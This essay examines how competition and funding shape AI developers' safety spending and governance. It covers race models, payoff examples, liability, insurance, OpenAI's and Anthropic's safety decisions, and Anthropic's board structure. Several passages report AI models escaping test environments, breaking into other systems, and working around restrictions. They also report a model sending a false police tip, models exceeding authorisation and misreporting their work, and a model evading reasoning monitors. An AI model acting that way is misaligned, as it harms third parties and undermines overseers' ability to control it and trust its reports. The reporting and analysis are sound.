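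These results rest on generous assumptions that safety work never makes the AI less useful, that taking longer over it loses no customers, and that auditors make no mistakes. Tsoy also assumes that AI saves the firms only a modest amount, so no firm can use it to drive the others out of business. The model has a single provider, although Tsoy argues that several would spend as much on safety and charge less, provided that firms found it hard to switch between them. Most importantly, Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The theory suits the market for customer-service chatbots fairly well, but it is little help in predicting whether a developer will spend another three months looking for a rare but disastrous fault while a rival prepares to launch.

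### A race in which it does not

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race between several teams to build a very powerful AI, in which finishing first matters most. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

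A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens once in n races if there are n teams. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

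s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams lead to less safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose recklessness matters.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and μ is 2. At that value of μ, a team that drops all precautions gains an advantage equal to half the gap between the best and worst possible teams.

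| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how strong they and their rivals are, because some teams then learn that they need to take risks to win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety. A leader that sees a rival close behind also has to cut safety, while one with a long lead can be careful.

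Both results have exceptions. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is about 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

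Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Halving it cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60 percent to 20 percent. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But a merger would also leave one fewer developer that might refuse to help a government abuse its power, so the safest number of developers depends on which danger seems greater.

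These percentages are not forecasts, because the teams in the paper's model have no customers, face no regulators and race only once. But the model's basic mechanism needs only a large reward for finishing first, and Trout argues that frontier developers believe there is one. The paper does not support secrecy about safety tests, since the dangerous information in its model is about capability.

A start-up that spends more than it earns depends on investors who expect it to keep up with its rivals, so its managers may worry more about falling behind than about a rare accident. Studies that Trout cites link thin profit margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries. A developer that already has several years of funding, whether from shareholders or a ministry, can accept a delay more easily than one that has to impress investors next quarter.

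### Two developers and one safety test

Suppose two developers are each about to release a new AI system and can either run a long safety test or skip it. Using invented numbers, if both test, each earns 50. If only one tests, the other launches first and earns 70, leaving 30 for the one that tested. If both skip the test, neither gets a head start, and each earns 50 before any losses from an accident.

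Each skipped test adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs each developer 60 and the public 1,000. One skipped test therefore costs each developer 6 on average, and two cost 12.

| | B tests | B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 24, B gets 64 |
| A skips | A gets 64, B gets 24 | A gets 38, B gets 38 |

If B tests, A gets 64 by skipping and 50 by testing. If B skips, A gets 38 by skipping and 24 by testing. Whatever B does, A gets more by skipping, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and get 38 each, though they would get 50 each if both tested. The public's expected loss, which is not in the table, is 200 when both skip and 0 when both test.

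The example assumes that an accident hurts the careful developer as much as the careless one. That may be too strong, but bad news about one company does damage others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of how Volkswagen's emissions cheating, exposed in 2015, affected other German carmakers. The estimated damage to their reputations equaled a loss of 34.6 percent of a year's US sales, or 23.5 percent after counting the buyers who switched to them from Volkswagen.

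Now suppose any developer that skips the test has to pay the public's expected loss from skipping, which is 10 percent of 1,000, or 100. If B tests, A gets −36 by skipping and 50 by testing. If B skips, A gets −62 by skipping and 24 by testing. Each developer now does better by testing, whatever the other does, so both test and earn 50 each.

A much smaller charge would also work. Skipping earns a developer 14 more than testing in either case, so any charge above 14 is enough. A government does not have to measure the public's loss accurately, as long as the developer expects to pay a reasonable part of it.

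Customers could solve the problem without a government by refusing to buy untested systems. Skipping the test brings a developer 20 in extra revenue and costs it 6 in expected accident losses. If enough customers refused, the extra revenue would fall below 6 and both developers would test. Customers are more likely to refuse when an accident would hurt them, as in Tsoy's market, than when it would hurt strangers.

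Two state-funded projects racing each other face the same payoffs as the companies in the table if their governments value a lead in military power or prestige as much as companies value revenue. A government might count its own citizens' losses when a company would not, and it would test if it counted more than 14 of the 100. But a government that feared losing a war might give those losses very little weight, and it has even less reason to count losses abroad. It would also be harder to make a government pay for an accident than a company, because no court can reliably force one powerful state to compensate another.

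### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits are the most familiar way to impose such a charge. In the example, a skipped test is followed by an accident one time in ten, so the developer must expect to pay more than 140 in damages per accident for skipping to cost it more than 14 on average. A developer that could pay only 100 before going bankrupt, which lawyers call judgment-proof, would still skip the test. A developer that expects a government rescue may also skip it.

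Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay a judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it, but many start-ups probably could not. It was unclear whether Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, could have paid, although its cash would now cover such a judgment several times over. However, a serious AI disaster might cost far more than $20 billion.

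Victims also have to prove who caused the harm, which may be very difficult if it came from many AI agents interacting. Moving existing liability from the businesses that use AI to the developer may do little for safety. In Tsoy's model, a developer that takes over part of its customers' liability charges them higher fees, and safety stays the same. Creating new liability raises safety if training can prevent the accidents it covers. If training mostly cannot prevent them, the extra cost lowers profits and may reduce spending on safety.

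Liability does little to encourage basic safety research, because a developer pays for the research alone while its rivals can copy the results. The research also costs the same no matter how few customers the developer has. Governments usually address this problem with grants, and the problem is one of the clearest reasons to spend public money on AI safety even if developers remain private.

Insurers could in principle charge a developer every year for the risk of a distant lawsuit. They can inspect the developer, lower its premiums if it takes precautions, and refuse to cover it if it does not. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results. Trout also cites a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve environmental outcomes.

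But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. In the two-developer example, the size of this effect depends on the premium. Suppose a developer is liable for 200 after an accident and an insurer covers all of it. If the insurer charges developers that skip the test an extra 20, the additional loss it expects from them, skipping is unprofitable. If it charges every developer the same premium, skipping again earns 14 more, and the insurance cancels the effect of the liability. This is a practical concern because the US government's insurance programmes for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge roughly flat rates.

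Insurers cover few of the worst risks. Their policies typically exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap what they pay for each claim. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. Tomei and colleagues also point out that many industries rely on the same few AI systems, so one fault could produce claims across those industries at once. In other industries, insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance.

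Trout proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, preferably through a single specialised insurer or a mutual company owned by the developers. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut its safety standards, and it could pay for research that benefits every developer. The proposal suits the problem well because it focuses on harms that do not affect what customers will pay. An obvious weakness is that developers who own their insurer would be setting their own standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so Trout's enthusiasm for insurance deserves some caution, although the article openly discusses the industry's failures.

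### Can investors demand safety?

Tomei and colleagues also hope that investors will examine AI risks before putting in money. They describe an investment's value to a cautious investor as

E − λσ

where E is the average return the investor expects, σ measures how much the return could vary, and λ measures how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose that a developer's fast plan has an average return of 100 and a σ of 40, while its careful plan has an average return of 95 and a σ of 20. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values the fast plan at 80 and the careful plan at 85, and so prefers caution. With a λ of 0.1, the values are 96 and 93, and the investor prefers speed. Tomei and colleagues think that λ falls during an AI boom, which would make investors least cautious when developers are raising the most money.

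Even a very cautious investor may ignore harm to outsiders, because E and σ normally measure only the investor's own returns. Institutional investors such as pension funds have wider interests because they often own shares in many companies. In the two-developer example, the developers together earn 100 if both test, 88 if one skips testing and 76 if both skip it. A fund with equal stakes in both would therefore want both to test. It would have a further reason to want this if it also owned shares in businesses that an accident would damage.

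A developer with a small stake in its rival could still profit from skipping safety spending. In the example, it would need to own about 54 percent of the rival before skipping stopped being profitable, roughly four times Google's share of Anthropic. A pension fund with equal stakes in both developers has the right incentive, but it may have too few votes to act on it, and it would also profit if the two stopped competing on price. Investors have made some demands, such as a proposal at Apple's 2024 annual meeting for a report on the company's use of AI. It asked only for disclosure and failed, although more than a third of the votes supported it.

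There is little evidence on which kinds of funder care most about safety. Dave and colleagues simulated an AI industry with six developers and four types of funder: venture capital firms, corporate investors, governments and foundations. Language models played the developers, the funders and a regulator in some runs, while simpler rules controlled them in others. The government funders put more weight on safety, but only because the researchers had instructed the language model playing them to prioritise it. In the rule-based runs, governments and foundations used the same formula, which rewarded developers for growing and for having few accidents. The formulas for venture capital and corporate investors also penalised accidents.

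The researchers also ran the simulation with no funders. The effect on how far one developer dominated the market was small or changed direction from run to run, so they drew no conclusion. They did not report testing whether replacing private funders with public ones made developers safer.

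## What have developers done when safety clashed with revenue?

In economic models, a developer skips safety work when doing so is profitable. Real developers have also made public safety promises, which should make skipping that work more embarrassing. Several of these promises have since become expensive to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic broke or rewrote some of them, but both have also held back models they could have sold. Their motives are harder to establish than their actions, because the cautious choice was often also in their own interest.

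### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity. The non-profit's board, on which investors had no seats, controlled the for-profit company. By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

On 17 November four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's compute but had no vote on the board, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. A mass departure would probably have ended the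 share sale, which was worth millions of dollars to some employees. Within five days of the dismissal the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats. Microsoft later received a seat as a non-voting observer.

The directors had full legal control of OpenAI, but they could not replace its staff, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable. It is unclear whether the dispute was about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board could not oversee safety, even though no particular product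 was in dispute.

Employees also had reasons besides money to want Altman back. Many liked him, the board had explained almost nothing, and it is hard to be the only person on a team who has not signed the letter. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a large supplier and the staff could overrule a board designed to be independent of investors, but weaker evidence that they overruled a safety decision.

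### A promised fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The Next Web describes the pledge more broadly, as 20 percent of the company's compute. Under OpenAI's wording, if its compute later grew tenfold, it could keep the promise with 2 percent of the new total.

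Chips were scarce when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a safety team at OpenAI, and any that the team used could not also serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next product. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune then reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

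Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The company said it would spread the work across its other research teams. Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation for the missing compute, but office politics may also have contributed, because Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier. The pledge had no milestones within its four years and no reporting requirement, so outsiders could not check how much of it OpenAI delivered.

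### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, saying that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

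A developer with strict rules may lose customers to one without them. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changing risks, which makes sense for some risks. If a rival's model will already explain how to make a poison, refusing to explain it protects few people. The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled model adds a danger of its own.

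Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that the new framework came after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The clause commits OpenAI to react much like the leader in the race model, who cuts safety when a rival gets close, but only under certain conditions.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic removed that wording in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026.

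Anthropic's old promise had always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces it through the policy's earlier versions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic therefore had a written exception similar to OpenAI's six months before OpenAI did. It was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct people who thought the promise was unconditional.

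| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards cannot keep risks acceptable | An implied promise to pause, unless rivals lacked equivalent safeguards | No promise to pause |
| Current protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by state hackers | A future commitment for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
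| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Work towards published but non-binding goals, once a model can fit two years of past progress into one |
| Reports on risk | Mostly about individual models | An overall assessment every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

The row on AI research soon mattered in practice, because by November Anthropic was warning investors that it might "imminently" meet its framework's definition of dramatic acceleration. Under the old policy, it would have had to make a written case for safety well before then.

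Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. It also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

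That last reason is at least partly commercial, because a company that might have to stop training models is a riskier investment, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. There is no public evidence that an investor asked for the change. The argument that a careful developer must stay at the frontier may be correct, but it could justify dropping almost any costly promise.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. Both views can be true, since the public learns more about Anthropic's risks from its new reports, but Anthropic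 decides what to do about those risks. Anthropic can also change the rules quickly. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July.

Version 3.0 came out on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, two days before Amodei refused it. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a rewrite of this size takes longer than a day. But in one week Anthropic gave up a safety commitment because of its competitors and kept two others under a direct threat from its government. One difference is that refusing the Pentagon endangered a small contract and an uncertain amount of other business, while a long pause could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers.

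### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks later, Anthropic declined to put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use its hacking ability to secure their own software. Version 3.0 had removed the framework's references to cyber operations, so the decision seems to have gone beyond Anthropic's written promises.

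Anthropic's stated reason was the leap in hacking ability, and outside evidence partly supports it. Epoch AI's June review of the public results, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch thought the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

The restriction also suited Anthropic's business. A model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of publicity, and the selected organisations got to know a product they might later buy. Limited access required fewer chips, and Anthropic was so short of chips that it paid extra for short-term compute later in the year. The model may also have helped Anthropic in Washington, where officials who had just shut the company out wanted to know more about the model.

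These benefits make it hard to call the decision a pure sacrifice, but Anthropic did give up some sales. In June it released a safer version for general use, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". If Anthropic had restricted the model only for publicity, it would have had little reason to weaken the version it finally sold. But the restriction lasted about two months, and Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that it could easily afford the delay.

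### OpenAI slows one model and cancels another

OpenAI faced a more expensive choice in August. Its framework required it to slow development of any model that might have "critical" hacking ability until it had suitable safeguards. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that level of ability in its next flagship model, Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

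The pause was awkwardly timed because both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI could have used Anthropic's position as an excuse to continue, but it instead extended its pause to some other model work, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes.

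OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Another break-in just before a listing would have been very damaging. Several senior safety staff had also left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more researchers would have left.

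OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and limited its strongest hacking features to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company added monitoring for misbehaviour to every external use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". The company also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI kept its commitment on hacking but released the model without solving this monitoring problem, which it disclosed.

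On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Developers have a commercial reason to fix this kind of safety problem, because customers would have noticed both faults and a business cannot rely on an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on sale already, so cancelling the upgrade cost it less than cancelling a flagship would have. But the cancellation came shortly before its annual developer conference, where it would normally have new products to show.

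### Anthropic cuts off its tests from the internet

Anthropic's confidence in August did not last. It already knew of tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other systems after staff mistakenly gave them an internet connection. On 9 October, it disclosed further cases, some involving US government websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

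Anthropic said the impact was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This made the tests less realistic, because many customers buy Claude to work on the internet. A model may also recognise an artificial test more easily and behave better in it. But customers could still buy and use Claude as before, so the immediate loss of revenue was probably small.

The company also had strong self-interested reasons to act. It was in the middle of its stock market listing, when hiding a serious problem from investors can lead to lawsuits, and it was still fighting a government that called it a security threat. The suspension is better evidence of how Anthropic responds to a visible embarrassment than of how it would treat a risk that nobody outside the company had noticed.

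### Researchers who left

Some of the people closest to these decisions thought them inadequate. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and concentrating on beating each other.

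Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had a financial reason to stay quiet. That makes his stated fears more credible, but it does not make his forecast more accurate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He was giving his personal view. The company had said in August that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause.

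David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October, days after the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he praised his former colleagues in an essay for The Atlantic but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He told Simon (2026) that the culture was "broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

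Robinson wants AI companies to copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Many American nuclear plants are privately owned, so his comparison is not an argument against private funding. But their owners need a government licence to start a reactor, while OpenAI decided for itself when Astra was ready.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is that skilled researchers are hard to replace, which gives them leverage. OpenAI's employees showed this in 2023, although they used their leverage to bring back the chief executive. They also threatened to leave together and had another employer waiting. A researcher who resigns alone mostly attracts press coverage and leaves the developer with one fewer person inside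 to object. Bengio's advice would work best if many people followed it at once, or if the departures persuaded governments to act.

### How much do developers spend on safety?

Spending would be a better guide to priorities than promises or resignations, but the best-known figure, OpenAI's 20 percent, was a pledge rather than a measure of actual spending. Many estimates of the share of staff who work on safety have no traceable source and are not worth repeating.

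Even a developer that wanted to report honestly how much it devotes to safety would have to decide what counts as safety work. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra makes the model safer for the public and also stops it from deleting a customer's files. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is both alignment research and product development. A developer could report a very high or very low share depending on how it defines safety work.

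In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed that major technology companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. That figure cannot be used to estimate a company's safety spending, because developers keep much of their work secret and a paper may cost a few thousand dollars or many millions. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published goals. This would be easier to check, because an outside auditor could verify the amount if Anthropic defined in advance what counted.

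### Why the public cases are hard to interpret

Companies usually announce their own restraint, while former staff and reporters reveal most of the lapses. The public may never hear about a test that a manager quietly shortened without incident, or a dangerous project that a careful manager stopped early. All of the cases in this section involve OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI may have faced similar choices with less publicity, so their absence is weak evidence of how they behaved.

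Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while its models became much better at working alone and breaking into computers. During the same period, the company loosened its future commitments but handled one particular model more cautiously. More money may have encouraged the looser commitments and paid for the extra caution, but more capable models could explain both changes.

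In each case where OpenAI or Anthropic held back a model, the company gave up a few weeks or months of sales, part of the market, or an upgrade to an existing product. Neither gave up its place at the frontier. Anthropic never had to decide whether to keep its implied promise to pause, because it dropped the promise first.

Private funding may be the reason, but a government laboratory racing a foreign rival might have done the same. No similar government-funded developer exists for comparison. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had no shareholders, approved the Detroit reactor despite its own advisers' doubts because it feared delaying an important programme.

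## Can ownership and voting rules protect safety decisions from investors?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they could not keep him out. So legal control of a developer is not enough to protect a safety decision. It still helps, because directors whom investors can replace will find it even harder to hold back a profitable model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that stop investors from choosing most or all of their directors.

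### What Delaware law requires of directors

Both companies are public benefit corporations under a 2013 Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend heavily on safety, but if sued, they may have to argue that the spending will eventually benefit shareholders. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a measure that the controlling owners of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had adopted against a minority shareholder, eBay. The owners said they were protecting the site's community-minded culture, but the court found this reason insufficient.

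Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than directors of an ordinary corporation. They must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. The benefit named in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

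Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance them. Those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent. According to Anthropic, its May 2026 funding round valued it at $965 billion, so 2 percent was then worth about $19 billion. Now that it is listed, about 24,000 shares are enough at the listing price of $83, and a small charity that cares about AI safety could afford that many.

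Winning such a case would be much harder. Courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something that a sensible person could approve. This test protects a hasty board almost as well as it protects a cautious board from its investors. If Anthropic's board delayed a model for six months and a hedge fund sued over the lost profits, the directors would win by showing that they had studied the test results and discussed the danger. If they instead released the model at once and the charity sued, they would probably win by showing that they had studied the same results and discussed the drawbacks of waiting.

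People who own no shares cannot bring this kind of case, even if the model endangers them. They can sue for damages only after it has hurt them. A company can also give up its public benefit status if its directors propose it and shareholders with a majority of the votes approve, unless its charter requires a larger majority.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for adding a trust to its structure. It argued that public benefit status lets directors consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to the people their decisions affect.

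### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from Anthropic's shareholders, owns the company's only share of Class T stock. The share has no financial value but lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust's power grew in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

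Anthropic's seven co-founders control the other three seats through a company that owns a single Class F share. This share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Investors who bought stock in the listing split the remaining 49.9 percent with the other ordinary shareholders. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, those shares become ordinary shares and split the same 49.9 percent.

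The founders' votes do not depend on their wealth. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4 percent of the company, and has promised to give away 80 percent of this stake. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's vote follows the split among the ordinary shares. Disagreement among the founders could therefore let outside investors decide three board seats, though not the trust's four. Rijo found two irrevocable agreements that let Amodei vote the shares of two charities, which might give him extra influence in such a vote.

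Shortly before the listing, trustees chose their own successors and served one-year terms, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). In October 2026 the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic says trustees own none of its shares and receive only pay for their service. A person familiar with the matter told Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, that this pay is hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

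Until October, outsiders knew little about how anyone could change these arrangements. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, complained that a trust that could block important decisions operated under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus.

Before the listing, turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several kinds of shareholders. But a large enough majority of investors could end the trust's power without the trustees' consent, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees, voting together, can now overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes on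 only a few matters. Rijo found that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor.

Employees may defend Anthropic's mission better than a pension fund would, because many joined the company for it. But they also own ordinary stock, so delaying a model could make them poorer.

The trust's share has no end date, but the founders' share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. If that happens, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each with a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Ordinary shareholders would elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If each of those three were in a different group, investors would need three annual meetings, or a little over two years, to replace them all.

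### Investors want a delayed model released

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model but delays its release for six months because testers found that it could help amateurs make a biological weapon. Its investors think the danger is exaggerated and want the company to sell the model now.

Investors cannot order the release of a model. Delaware law puts a company's board in charge of managing it, and boards leave most product decisions to executives. It is less clear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to refer such decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework gave these decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the trust.

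Investors would need to replace directors to overrule the executives. They could nominate candidates for the founders' three seats at the next annual meeting, which might be most of a year away, but they would lose by 50.1 percent to 49.9 percent even if every other shareholder supported them. They have no vote on the trust's four seats, so they could not replace any directors before the six-month delay ended.

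The trust could act much faster. Delaware law lets shareholders replace directors by signing a document instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids this. The trust is the only holder of its class of stock, so it could probably remove a director in a day. Finding a good replacement takes longer. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, left in May 2026, and loops noted that the seat was still empty on 7 October. Because the trust had not replaced him, its directors lost their majority for those months. They held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive broke ties under the rules at the time.

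Even with all four seats filled, the trustees cannot order their directors to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, published in the anonymous newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Their directors owe the company the same balancing duty as the other three directors and must use their own judgement. If one of the four sides with the founders, the trust loses the vote and can only replace that director and try again.

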